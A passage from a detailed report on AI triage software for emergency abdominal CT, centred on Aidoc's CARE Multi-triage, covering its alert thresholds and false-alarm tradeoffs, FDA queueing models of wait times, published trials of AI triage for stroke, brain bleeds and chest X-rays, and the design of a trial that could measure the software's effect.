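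Some of that gap is surely progress, since the a2z model dates from 2024, but some may come from the scans. About 40% of the cases the a2z model missed were subtle or mild, and the correct answers came from an automated reading of reports, which introduces errors. For diverticulitis, a2z reported an AUC of 0.940 on those 5,444 scans and 0.995 in the later test for its FDA filing, where radiologists set the answers. Either a better model or a cleaner test could explain the rise. If Aidoc's specificity for appendicitis were 95% in a hospital instead of 97.8%, the share of flags that were correct at a prevalence of 7.7% would drop from 79% to about 62%.

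### What a hospital gains and loses by changing the setting

About half the scans in Aidoc's test sets were positive, which makes missed cases look more common relative to false alarms than they would be at realistic prevalences. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 scans, with appendicitis on 7.7% of them and ischemia on 0.5%.

| Finding and setting | Cases not flagged | False alarms | Flags that would be correct |
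|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis, point 1 | 5 | 1,062 | 42% |
| Appendicitis, default | 16 | 199 | 79% |
| Appendicitis, point 4 | 27 | None in the test, but up to about 240 is plausible | At least 76% |
| Ischemia, point 1 | 1.4 | 594 | 8% |
| Ischemia, default | 1.7 | 371 | 12% |
| Ischemia, point 4 | 5.1 | 74 | 38% |

One can express each change of setting as a price, the number of false alarms avoided for each additional case left unflagged:

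price = (drop in false alarm rate / drop in sensitivity) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

Moving ischemia from the default to point 4 avoids almost 90 false alarms for each additional case the software misses. The same change looked unfavorable in the test set, but at this prevalence the choice is hard. Radiologists still read unflagged scans in the normal order, but that may be too late to save dying bowel. The default is defensible if radiologists keep opening ischemia alerts promptly even though seven in eight are wrong. If they start to ignore the alerts, the stricter setting could save more bowel despite its lower sensitivity. Point 1 is much harder to justify because it adds about 650 false alarms for each additional case it catches.

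For appendicitis, the stricter setting avoids about 18 false alarms for each additional case it leaves unflagged. That is fewer than for ischemia, but most patients with appendicitis can safely wait for a routine reading, so a hospital with a crowded worklist might well accept the tradeoff.

Abscess, small bowel obstruction, ischemia, pelvic fracture and renal stone produce about 70% of the false flags at the default setting. Abscess is the easiest to improve. Moving it alone to point 4 lowers the share of clean scans with a false flag from 24% to 21.5%, with almost no additional missed abscesses. Moving appendicitis and diverticulitis to point 4 as well lowers the share to 18.5%, but raises the number of misses from 12 to 18 among the 426 positives for the three findings.

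Each finding's setting also affects patients with the other findings, because a false abscess flag can put a scan ahead of one showing a true bowel obstruction. The FDA scientists' framework takes this into account, but it treats the tools' errors as independent and allows each patient only one disease per type of scan. Both simplifications are doubtful for abdominal CT, where several diseases often appear together. A hospital could avoid them by running the software on a few thousand of its own recent scans and counting the flags before any alerts reach radiologists.

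## Queueing models: who waits less and who waits longer

The same software can save an hour in one hospital and almost nothing in another, depending on how long scans wait to be read. FDA scientists built a mathematical model to estimate the time saved. They described it in a 2023 preprint, *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, and published a version in the journal *Queueing Systems* in 2024 as *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*.

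### How the model works

Scans arrive at random, at an average of λ per hour, and one radiologist can read μ scans per hour. The traffic intensity, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of her time she spends reading. When ρ is 0.5, a new scan has a 50% chance of being read immediately. As ρ approaches 1, the queue grows without limit.

Without the software, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. With it, she reads flagged scans first, and if one arrives while she is reading an unflagged scan, she stops to read it and then returns to the other. The FDA scientists acknowledge that some radiologists would rather finish the scan in front of them, but many triage tools are built on the expectation that radiologists will look at flagged scans immediately.

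The software splits the arriving scans into two streams:

flagged scans per hour: λ₊ = [π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)] × λ

unflagged scans per hour: λ₋ = [π × (1 − Se) + (1 − π) × Sp] × λ

Here π is the share of scans with an urgent finding, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The flagged stream contains correct flags and false alarms, and the unflagged stream contains missed cases and scans correctly left unflagged.

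When everything waits in one line, the average wait before reading is

wait = (1/μ) × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The same formula works for flagged scans, using only their own traffic intensity, ρ₊ = λ₊/μ, because an unflagged scan never holds up a flagged one. Unflagged scans have to wait for both kinds. If all scans take equally long to read on average, their wait is

wait = (1/μ) × [1 / ((1 − ρ₊) × (1 − ρ)) − 1]

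The preprint also covers two radiologists, unequal reading times and emergencies that interrupt everything else, which require heavier mathematics.

### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average (μ = 6) and 5.4 scans arrive each hour, so ρ is 0.9. An urgent finding appears on 15% of the scans. The software flags 97% of those and wrongly flags 24% of the rest, the rate estimated above for CARE Multi-triage.

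Without the software, the average wait is 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90 minutes. The software flags 35% of scans, or about 1.89 per hour, so ρ₊ is 0.315. Flagged scans wait 10 × 0.315/0.685, or about 4.6 minutes, and unflagged scans wait about 136 minutes.

| Scans | Share of all scans | Average wait | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent and flagged | 14.6% | 4.6 minutes | 85 minutes less |
| Urgent but missed | 0.4% | 136 minutes | 46 minutes more |
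| Not urgent but flagged | 20.4% | 4.6 minutes | 85 minutes less |
| Not urgent and unflagged | 64.6% | 136 minutes | 46 minutes more |

The average wait over all scans is still 90 minutes. The radiologist does the same amount of work in either order, so the software can only shift waiting time between patients.

The average wait for urgent scans, including those the software misses, falls from 90 minutes to 8.5. The 3% that it misses account for almost half of the remaining 8.5 minutes. At this workload, the software would miss one urgent scan about every 41 hours. Patients with false flags receive more than half of all the minutes saved, because false flags outnumber correct ones.

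The result depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. At 3 scans an hour, the average wait without software is 10 minutes. Flagging cuts the average to 2.1 minutes for flagged scans and raises it to 14.2 minutes for the others, so urgent scans save seven or eight minutes on average. At 5.7 scans an hour, about one more every three hours than in the main example, the average wait without software would be 190 minutes.

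With a second radiologist and the same 5.4 scans an hour, the average wait would drop to about two and a half minutes for everyone, even without the software. But a radiologist costs far more than a software license, and many hospitals can't find one to hire.

The preprint contains a similar example with one radiologist, a traffic intensity of 0.8, and a tool with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. Its text gives a saving of about an hour, which can't be right because the average wait without the tool is 40 minutes. The formulas give a saving of 36 minutes, as does a chart in the preprint for a nearly identical tool.

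### The best setting for the queue

A more sensitive setting misses fewer urgent scans, but it also makes urgent scans wait behind more false alarms. The next table repeats the example for three of Aidoc's settings, using the sensitivities and false-flag rates from earlier sections.

| Setting | Flagged scans wait | Unflagged scans wait | Average for all urgent scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 (most sensitive) | 13 minutes | 218 minutes | 16 minutes |
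| Default | 4.6 minutes | 136 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Point 4 (most specific) | 1.8 minutes | 108 minutes | 10 minutes |

Point 1 does worst, even though it misses the fewest cases, because it flags more than 60% of scans and so does little to show which ones to read first. The default beats point 4 by less than two minutes, and only if the radiologist responds to every flag. At the default setting, 58% of the flags in this example are false alarms. If that led her to put off opening even a few flagged scans, point 4 could easily do better.

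### Does the software deprioritize anyone?

In the file the FDA published, Aidoc says that its software does not remove or deprioritize any scan in the reading queue. According to the same file, a suspect case "receives attention earlier" than it would under standard care. In the worked example, that earlier attention makes 65% of scans wait 46 minutes longer.

Aidoc's statement accurately describes what the software does. It sends an alert without changing the worklist, so an unflagged scan keeps its place, and a radiologist who is worried about that patient can open the scan at any time. If the software crashes, the department reads scans in its usual order. Regulators have good reason to distinguish this from a product that marks scans as normal and moves them to the bottom of the list or removes them. Such a product would be considerably more dangerous, because a missed case might then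 go unread for a day.

If a radiologist reads one scan earlier, she reads another later, unless she would otherwise have been idle. The second patient waits longer whether the software moved that scan down or moved others up, so telling a hospital that the software "does not deprioritize" scans is misleading.

The delay depends on how many scans the department handles and what else is on its worklist. At 3 scans an hour, unflagged scans wait only about four minutes longer. If body CT made up a quarter of the worklist and the software did not analyze the rest, flagged scans would be under 9% of the total. With the other numbers unchanged, everything else would wait about 99 minutes instead of 90. That is a delay of about 9 minutes rather than 46, but it would affect more patients. Many of them would be people with routine X-rays, who can usually wait.

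FDA scientists take the delays seriously, calling triage tools "double-edged swords" in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. In May 2026, four months after clearing Aidoc's product, the FDA added the paper's software, multi-QuCAD, to its public catalog of tools for assessing devices. According to the catalog entry, developers can use the software to estimate time savings and "risks of delays", among other things. Aidoc's summary for CARE Multi-triage does not estimate the delays.

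### Several tools and several diseases

The original model has one tool and one disease. Multi-QuCAD handles several of each, so researchers can use it to study what happens to patients whose disease no tool looks for. It also offers two ways of ordering flagged scans. Under the "priority" protocol, the radiologist reads all flagged scans in order of arrival. Under the "hierarchical" protocol, the hospital ranks the diseases by urgency, and the radiologist reads scans flagged for the most urgent one first.

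The scientists tested it on four scenarios. Three of them use head scans, with average accuracy figures from FDA-cleared tools:

- A tool looks for a blocked large artery in the brain. Some other patients have a subdural hemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its outer covering), which no tool looks for.
- The hospital adds a tool for subdural hemorrhage.
- A third disease joins the queue, subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding over the surface of the brain), again with no tool of its own.

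For the demonstration, they ranked the blocked artery as most urgent, then subarachnoid hemorrhage, then subdural hemorrhage. They assumed a single radiologist and 30 minutes per scan. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, the average wait without any tool is then 120 minutes. Putting their inputs into their formulas gives these changes, for a radiologist who interrupts her work for flags:

| Tools in use | Blocked artery | Subarachnoid hemorrhage | Subdural hemorrhage |
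|---|---|---|---|
| Artery tool only | 109 minutes less | Not in this scenario | 7 minutes more |
| Both tools, one line for all flags | 102 minutes less | 24 minutes more | 104 minutes less |
| Both tools, artery flags first | 107 minutes less | 24 minutes more | 102 minutes less |

Adding the subdural tool shortens the wait for subdural patients by well over an hour and a half, although their disease is the least urgent in the ranking. Artery patients wait only a few minutes longer, but patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage, the second most urgent disease, wait 24 minutes longer. The choice of protocol barely affects the wait for subarachnoid patients, because it only reorders scans that already have a flag.

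Patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage would wait less if the subdural tool were less accurate. Both diseases show up on the same kind of scan, so each false alarm might move a subarachnoid patient up the queue. With enough false alarms, these patients wait less than they would with no tools at all, but the subdural patients lose part of their benefit.

The fourth scenario has nine diseases and four tools. The scientists chose its numbers at random to check the mathematics, so it doesn't represent any real department. Waits fell sharply for diseases B, C, E and H, which each had a tool. Waits for disease D fell slightly because of the accidental flags mentioned earlier. The remaining diseases also had no tool, and patients with them generally waited behind flagged patients.

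CARE Multi-triage creates the same divide among patients having abdominal CT. A patient with acute pancreatitis or an inflamed gallbladder gets a flag only by mistake. If 24% of these patients were flagged, the group would wait about 104 minutes on average in the worked example, 14 minutes longer than without the software. Products that cover more findings leave fewer urgent diseases without a flag, which is an argument for them as long as they don't raise too many false alarms.

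### The same flag for appendicitis and dying bowel

Aidoc's alerts are not ranked, so suspected intestinal ischemia gets no priority over suspected appendicitis, which can usually wait longer. Radiologists follow the priority protocol if they open flagged scans in order of arrival, and the hierarchical protocol if they use the labels to open suspected ischemia first.

The difference is small in the worked example. If ischemia appears on 0.5% of scans, as before, the software would flag about 4% of scans for ischemia, including false alarms, or one every four and a half hours.

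| What the radiologist does | Wait for scans with an ischemia flag | Wait for other flagged scans |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts her work for any flag, in order of arrival | 4.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| Interrupts her work for any flag, ischemia first | 0.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Finishes the scan she is on, then takes flags in order of arrival | 13.1 minutes | 13.1 minutes |
| Finishes the scan she is on, then takes ischemia first | 9.4 minutes | 13.6 minutes |

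Ranking saves ischemia patients about four minutes and makes other flagged patients wait about half a minute longer. About seven in ten ischemia flags would arrive with no other flagged scan ahead of them, so ranking would not move them up. Without ranking, the other three in ten would wait about 15 minutes on average. Ranking matters more when flags are common, and at Aidoc's most sensitive setting it would save ischemia patients about 12 minutes.

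Whether the radiologist stops reading one scan to open a flagged one makes a bigger difference, nearly nine minutes. Stopping for every flag would interrupt her about once an hour, and interruptions can cause mistakes in the scan she put aside. Stopping only for suspected ischemia would be much more manageable, even though most of those flags would be false. A hospital could adopt that rule without changing Aidoc's software.

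The table shows minutes saved, but saving a minute helps some patients more than others. Appendicitis is perhaps 15 times as common as ischemia on these scans, so a hospital could report a large average saving even if almost all of it went to patients who could have waited. For strokes, the 2023 preprint estimates how saved minutes affect outcomes. It uses a stroke treatment study's estimate that 3.9% of patients have less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they are treated, and assumes the benefit grows linearly, so that saving 40 minutes would help about 11%. The preprint has no equivalent estimate for abdominal conditions. A linear estimate would also be a poor fit for a condition like appendicitis, where the first hour of delay probably makes little difference.

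### Misses and the longest waits

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a tool that ranks eight findings by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top. They used arrival and reporting times from 1,408 chest X-rays at a university hospital to simulate about a million X-rays passing through the queue. Unlike the FDA scientists, they measured the time until the report was finished.

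The average wait for pneumothorax fell from 80 minutes to 36. Lower-ranked findings had smaller reductions, and the wait for the lowest-ranked, a foreign object, did not fall. The average wait for normal X-rays rose from 80 minutes to 114.

The longest wait for a pneumothorax rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. The software missed 18% of these cases, and a missed case could end up behind every flagged one. Baltruschat and colleagues tried a more sensitive setting that missed only 5%, but the longest wait rose further, to about 21 and a half hours. At that setting, many more false alarms could go ahead of each missed case.

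A limit on waiting worked better. Once an X-ray had waited for a set time, it went to the front of the list, flagged or not. The longest time for a pneumothorax fell to about 16 hours, close to what it had been without software, and the average rose by only three minutes. Aidoc's software misses far fewer cases than this one did, so the problem should be smaller, but a similar limit would protect the urgent scans it does miss while adding little delay. It would also help patients with diseases not on Aidoc's list.

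### How far to trust the models

In multi-QuCAD's tests, the calculated waits were mostly within 10% of the simulated ones. This shows that the formulas are sound, but the calculations and simulations rest on the same assumptions about hospitals. The scientists say they have not yet been able to check the version with several diseases against clinical data, because that would require knowing every patient's condition and when each scan arrived and was opened.

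Several of the assumptions make the software look better than it may be in practice. In the model, the radiologist responds to every flag, no matter how many false alarms she has seen that day. The baseline is a department that reads scans in order of arrival, except for emergencies, which go first with or without the software. A hospital whose physicians already label urgent scans well has less to gain. Alerts also arrive instantly in the model, but Aidoc's actual average of 45 seconds is too short to change much in a busy department.

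The 90-minute wait is also a long-run average. At a traffic intensity of 0.9, a queue that starts empty takes days to settle at that average. Real departments have rush hours and quiet nights, so the wait at any moment may be far from what a formula predicts from the daily average. Modeling busy and quiet periods separately is the best remedy.

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, FDA scientists and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested a queueing model's assumptions for Aidoc's tool for blood clots in the lung, using timestamps from 527,234 exams of all kinds. The random-arrival assumption fit the data very well. The assumed pattern of reading times fit well for most exams but less well for scans with a clot, because each radiologist had read so few of them. The scientists had to infer reading times from the gaps between finished reports because the hospital's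 system did not record when a radiologist opened a scan.

The model predicted that, with three radiologists on duty, patients with a clot would save 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, reasonably close to the 22 and 3 minutes observed at the hospital. The traffic intensity, calculated from the exam's arrival rates and reading times, is about 0.95 during working hours and 0.64 at other times, which explains most of the difference in time saved between the two periods.

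The close match is encouraging, but the number of radiologists was an estimate. The timestamps could not show how many were available, and the department's radiologists put it at three or four. With four, the predicted saving during working hours is close to zero, so the match depends on assuming three. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why savings differ between hospitals than for predicting them at a hospital that doesn't know its hourly staffing. Outside working hours, with one radiologist fewer and exams arriving slightly further apart, the same tool could have saved nearly an hour instead of two minutes.

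## Controlled experiments with AI triage

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published or registered a controlled study of CARE Multi-triage or any other triage software for abdominal CT. In a controlled study, investigators decide which scans, days or hospitals get the software, so they can attribute a change in waiting times to it rather than to other causes, such as a larger night shift.

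The "Clinical Proof" on Aidoc's product page is the accuracy test from the FDA file. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Detection Software for Acute Findings*, an older study on the company's website, also measured only accuracy, although its full title mentions worklist prioritization. In a set of about 200 stored abdominal scans, the software detected 93% of those with free gas, free fluid or fat stranding (haziness in the fat, often a sign of inflammation). The closest evidence on waiting times therefore comes from experiments with AI triage for brain hemorrhages, strokes and chest X-rays.

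### Hiding half the flags

Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020), in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, tested Aidoc's brain hemorrhage software at a university hospital in Rochester, New York. Over 14 days, the software analyzed 620 head CTs and flagged 122 for suspected hemorrhage. The researchers randomly hid the flag for 56 of these scans and showed it on the radiologists' worklist for the other 66. A radiologist looking at an unflagged scan couldn't tell whether the software had found nothing, had not run or had its flag hidden.

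The first report came an average of 73 minutes after a flagged scan and 132 minutes after a scan with a hidden flag. That 59-minute difference is very uncertain because the times varied widely (the standard deviations were 143 and 193 minutes) and a handful of very slow reports could account for much of it. Wismüller and Stockmaster called the result significant based on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. The 95% confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from about three minutes lost to two hours saved. The flags probably sped up reporting, but the trial did not measure whether anyone was treated sooner.

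Hiding individual flags also makes the software look better than it is. A scan with a hidden flag waits behind the flagged ones, so it waits longer than it would without the software. In the queueing example with a 90-minute average wait, if the trial hid half the flags, flagged scans would wait about 2 minutes and the rest about 109. The trial would show a reduction of 107 minutes, but a hospital that switched on all the flags would shorten those patients' waits by only 85. The distortion was probably small in Rochester, where about five flags a day appeared on the worklist. It would be larger for software that flags a third of all abdominal scans.

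A hospital can run this kind of experiment for longer. *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (2022) describes the same random hiding on 1,936 head CTs over 47 days, to check how accurately radiologists reported hemorrhages. Where the alert appears may also matter. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, researchers who later evaluated Aidoc's hemorrhage tool found no faster reporting and partly blamed a widget outside the worklist.

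### Stroke alerts in Houston

The best evidence that triage software can speed up treatment comes from research on strokes caused by a blocked large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot with a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested Viz.ai's software at four stroke centers in the Houston area over 14 months.

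The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the software and switches it on on a different date. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had more trainees to prepare. The researchers had ruled out randomizing individual patients because they feared that doctors who didn't know whether to expect an alert might make mistakes in an emergency.

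The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before the switch and 103 after. Adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, the time from arrival at the hospital to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of 100. The time from the start of the CT to the procedure fell by 9.8 minutes, so most of the gain came after the scan began.

In a stepped-wedge trial, patients treated with the software mostly come later than those treated without it, so any general improvement over the year could look like an effect of the software. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues adjusted for the calendar month, the estimate stayed at 11.3 minutes but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1. They also found no trend toward faster treatment before the switch, which makes a real effect more likely.

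Besides flagging scans, the software sent an alert to the phones of the whole stroke team, who could view the images and message one another in the same app. The alert usually arrived within five minutes of the scan, often before the images had reached the hospital's own viewing system. The researchers suggest that people may also have worked faster because colleagues could see the messages. The trial can't show how much of the 11 minutes came from detecting the blocked artery and how much from the group chat.

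The trial found no clear effect on recovery. Three months later, 42% of patients treated after the switch were living independently, compared with 32% of those treated before it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with an interval of 0.42 to 4.0, which is consistent with anything from serious harm to a large benefit. Based on the estimate in the FDA scientists' 2023 preprint, treating patients 11 minutes sooner would leave about 3% of them less disabled, an effect far too small for a trial of 243 patients to detect.

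Deaths, however, fell from 31% to 13%. The difference is statistically significant, but it is hard to believe that 11 minutes caused it. The later group had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious brain bleeds after treatment, though neither difference was significant by itself. The trial counted only patients who had a thrombectomy, so the two groups could also differ if the alerts changed which patients doctors chose to treat. The drop in deaths is therefore weak evidence that the software saves lives.

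### Faster reports but no earlier treatment

The largest experiment, LungIMPACT, ran at five hospital groups in England and tested triage of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had ordered.

Researchers randomized days instead of patients in a trial of qXR, X-ray software from the Indian company Qure.ai. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of how staff experienced the trial, explains that five weekdays in every two weeks were triage days. The software analyzed every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks on both kinds of day. On triage days, it also sent alerts so that suspicious X-rays would be reported immediately. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the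 new reading order from any help the software gives with interpretation.

| Median time from the X-ray to | Without triage | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| The report | 47 hours | 34.1 hours |
| An urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| A CT scan, if within two weeks | 8 days | 8 days |
| A diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| The start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

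Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Triage also didn't change how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use this kind of prioritization for X-rays ordered by family doctors.

The trial could have missed a small gain, because the researchers chose its size to detect a diagnosis ten days earlier and the reports came only 13 hours sooner. For CT scans within two weeks, the result was compatible with anything from 9% less time to 10% more, a range that includes a 13-hour gain (about 7% of eight days). Some patients may therefore have had their CT half a day earlier, though that is unlikely to matter much when diagnosis takes six weeks.

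Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the staff to report flagged X-rays at once and the capacity to arrange the next tests. An earlier London trial by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, a specially trained radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left the department, and patients with a suspicious result could have a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 with ordinary reporting, though only 49 patients had cancer. In LungIMPACT, only 88 X-rays on triage days led to a same-day CT, compared with 84 on the other days.

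Patients with acute abdominal pain wait for surgeons and operating rooms. If those are the bottleneck, reading the scan earlier may only make the wait for surgery longer.

Other studies are under way, including RADICAL, a randomized trial in Glasgow that uses the same software as LungIMPACT. Its main outcome is the time until someone decides whether the patient needs a CT, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*. For head scans, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Assess the Clinical Effectiveness in AI Prioritising CT Heads (ACCEPT)* describes a British observational study that is enrolling patients. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* is the protocol for a study that will compare the year before the introduction of Aidoc's software for blood clots in the lung with the year after.

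### Eight radiologists in Singapore

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) found a much larger improvement in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. They had eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital report 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The average turnaround time fell from 876 minutes to 82. For X-rays in the most urgent category, the median fell from 563 minutes to 19.

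All eight radiologists first read the X-rays without AI, in order of arrival. After a break of at least four weeks, they read the same X-rays again with the AI. Any benefit from having seen the images before would therefore count in the software's favor. A better crossover study has some readers start with the AI and others without it, or varies the order from one set of scans to the next. *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* describes a simulation that varied the order by scan. Two readers went through 1,795 head scans twice, using the software the first time for half of the scans and the second time for the other half.

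The second reading in Singapore also introduced two tools at once. One sorted the worklist by urgency, and the other drafted the report from the AI's findings, which the radiologist accepted or rejected. The median time to write a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Faster reporting shortens the wait for every X-ray in the queue, whatever the order. Triage alone would have made normal X-rays wait longer, because the software put them last, but their median turnaround fell from 672 minutes in the first reading to 64 in the second.

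The study can't isolate the effect of triage. In the second session, however, the most urgent X-rays took an average of 42 minutes, about half the average for all X-rays. We would expect roughly that result from moving them ahead in the queue, but it is based on only 28 X-rays.

The unaided figure of 876 minutes should also be treated with caution. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of a radiologist's reporting session, not from when the patient had the X-ray, and they warn that it does not represent how long a patient waited. The figure also seems too long for reading alone. Each radiologist had about 132 X-rays on average. Even at four minutes each, these would take less than nine hours, and the average X-ray would be finished about halfway through. An average of more than 14 hours probably includes breaks or other work.

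### What carries over from stroke to the abdomen

The Houston alert concerned one finding and went to one team. A stroke doctor was already evaluating the patient, in person or by video, and the team knew what to do if the scan showed a blocked artery. Before the switch, the median time from the start of the CT to the thrombectomy was 85 minutes, so saving ten minutes cut the delay by more than a tenth.

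No single team treats all 14 of the abdominal findings that Aidoc's tool flags. An obstructing kidney stone may need a urologist, an abscess may need a drain, and a broken pelvis may need an orthopedic surgeon. Mild diverticulitis often needs no procedure. A hospital could send each alert to the right specialist, but it would have to set up and staff several response plans instead of one.

For appendicitis, the minutes saved by a faster report could easily be lost before surgery. Jenkins, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Radiology-to-Surgical Consultation Timing for Suspected Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* that the steps between the scan and the call to a surgeon vary substantially among emergency departments. Surgery can usually wait a few hours, so a report that arrives half an hour earlier at two in the morning may only add half an hour to the wait for the morning's operating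 list.

Dying bowel and a torn aorta are much more like a stroke, because a surgeon or catheter specialist may be able to act as soon as someone recognizes the problem. Severe bleeding from the spleen or liver is similar, except that trauma teams often don't need an alert.

For bowel ischemia, a flag could save more time than it does for stroke. Doctors in Houston suspected a stroke before they ordered the scan. Ischemia is easier to mistake for something less serious, so the scan may be labeled routine and wait a long time to be read. But most ischemia flags would probably be false alarms, so a radiologist should confirm the finding before a surgical team is paged. Paging the team automatically, as the Houston hospitals did for stroke, would soon frustrate the surgeons.

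### A trial that would settle the question

A good trial for abdominal CT would randomize days within each hospital, as LungIMPACT did. The software would analyze every scan but send alerts only on some days, so the researchers would know which scans it would have flagged on the others. This would avoid most of the distortion from hiding individual flags, because scans with visible and hidden flags would seldom be in the same queue. Each day should begin at a quiet hour, when few scans remain from the day before. Radiologists might behave differently on the two kinds of days, but they would at least know whether to expect alerts.

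The trial should include every adult who has an emergency abdominal CT, whether or not the software flags the scan. An independent panel would diagnose each patient from the images, surgical findings and later records, without knowing whether the software was in use that day. The main comparison would cover patients with bowel ischemia, a torn aorta, free gas or serious bleeding, so that common but less urgent findings such as appendicitis don't dominate the average.

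The main outcome should be the time from the end of the scan to the start of treatment. The hospitals would also record when a radiologist opened the scan, when the report appeared and when a surgeon or other specialist heard about the result. If the report came 40 minutes sooner but treatment began at the same time, those records would show which later steps took longer.

A second randomization could test the response to urgent findings. On half of the alert days and half of the other days, a radiologist who confirmed one would trigger a fixed response, such as an immediate call to the surgeon and a request for an operating room. This would separate the effect of reading sooner from the effect of organizing treatment better, which the Houston trial could not do. Report drafting and other AI tools would have to be the same on all days.

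The hospitals should set the software's alert threshold beforehand, to suit the number of alerts their radiologists can handle. Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026), in *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, did this for the hospitals in the Glasgow trial, aiming to flag 15% of X-rays. In their test set, one version of the software caught 83% of suspicious X-rays when it flagged 24% of all X-rays, but only 60% at the stricter threshold.

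The trial must also record which patients wait longer. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a review of research on brain scans, found that neither of the two studies of triage before reading had examined harm from delaying unflagged scans. An abdominal trial should report the average and longest waits for urgent cases the software misses, patients with conditions it does not look for (such as pancreatitis), and other scans on the same worklist.

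Such a trial would have to be large. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

Reporting times in Rochester had a standard deviation of about 170 minutes, so a trial would need about 1,130 patients with the condition in each group to detect a 20-minute reduction. To find that many patients, the trial would need about 29,000 scans for appendicitis, at a prevalence of 7.7%, or about 450,000 for ischemia alone, at the assumed 0.5%.

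Combining the most urgent findings makes the trial feasible. If 2% of scans showed at least one of them, 100,000 scans would include about 2,000 such patients, enough to detect a saving of about 21 minutes. Five hospitals that each scanned 20,000 patients a year could complete the trial in a year. The trial would need somewhat more scans in practice, because patients scanned on the same day share the same staff and backlog, and treatment times may vary more than reporting times. LungIMPACT included almost as many X-rays in about a year and a half, without individual consent.

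A trial of this size could show whether patients with the most urgent conditions get treatment sooner, but probably not whether more of them survive. If half of ischemia patients died without triage, detecting a drop in the death rate to 45% would take more than 3,000 ischemia patients, and finding that many would require over 600,000 scans.

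## Observation of triage software in routine use

No hospital appears to have published results from using CARE Multi-triage, either in the United States or in Europe, where Aidoc has since gained approval to sell it. Eleven months after the FDA's decision, there seems to be no conference abstract, independent evaluation or measured false-alarm rate. The published results are for older tools that each look for a single condition, and they are mixed.

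### Who uses the product

WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, comes closest to being a named user. Heidi Beilis, its chief medical officer of diagnostics, says on Aidoc's product page that WellSpan has integrated numerous AI tools and that this one "can directly address core challenges in the field". She does not say that WellSpan has installed it.

The same page advertises deployment at over 1,600 medical centers, which is the number of sites with any Aidoc software. The page still lists the chest findings that the FDA cleared in February as "coming soon", so the number probably dates from the abdominal tool's first weeks on the market, when few hospitals can have been running it. By August the total was nearly 2,000 hospitals, according to Mercy (2026), a hospital group based in St. Louis, but that total doesn't show how many use the abdominal tool.

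MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events involving medical devices, also appears to contain no public reports about CARE Multi-triage. This is only weak reassurance. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, but someone has to notice the connection first. If the software missed a case of dying bowel and a radiologist read the scan two hours later, in its normal turn, the hospital would probably blame the delay on a busy night rather than on the software.

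### Mercy's figures for the whole platform

Mercy reports a much larger effect than most independent researchers have found. According to Mercy, the time from scan to result for the most urgent cases fell from 19.8 hours to 1.3. It began installing Aidoc's platform in January 2025 and runs 13 AI tools in more than 50 hospitals. Together, the tools analyze about 2.5 million cases a year.

CARE Multi-triage probably contributed little or nothing to that. Mercy doesn't name the product, and says it deployed the 13 tools within four months, so most or all were probably running before the FDA cleared the abdominal product. The conditions Mercy mentions are blood clots, brain bleeds, aneurysms and fractures, which Aidoc's older tools cover.

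The improvement is also hard to interpret, because Mercy doesn't explain which scans took 19.8 hours. Emergency patients with a suspected stroke don't normally wait that long, so the average probably includes many outpatients, whose scans could well have been read much sooner with the software. But if 19.8 hours is the time for ordinary scans and 1.3 hours the time for flagged ones, the difference is larger than the time saved, because radiologists would have read some of the flagged scans early anyway.

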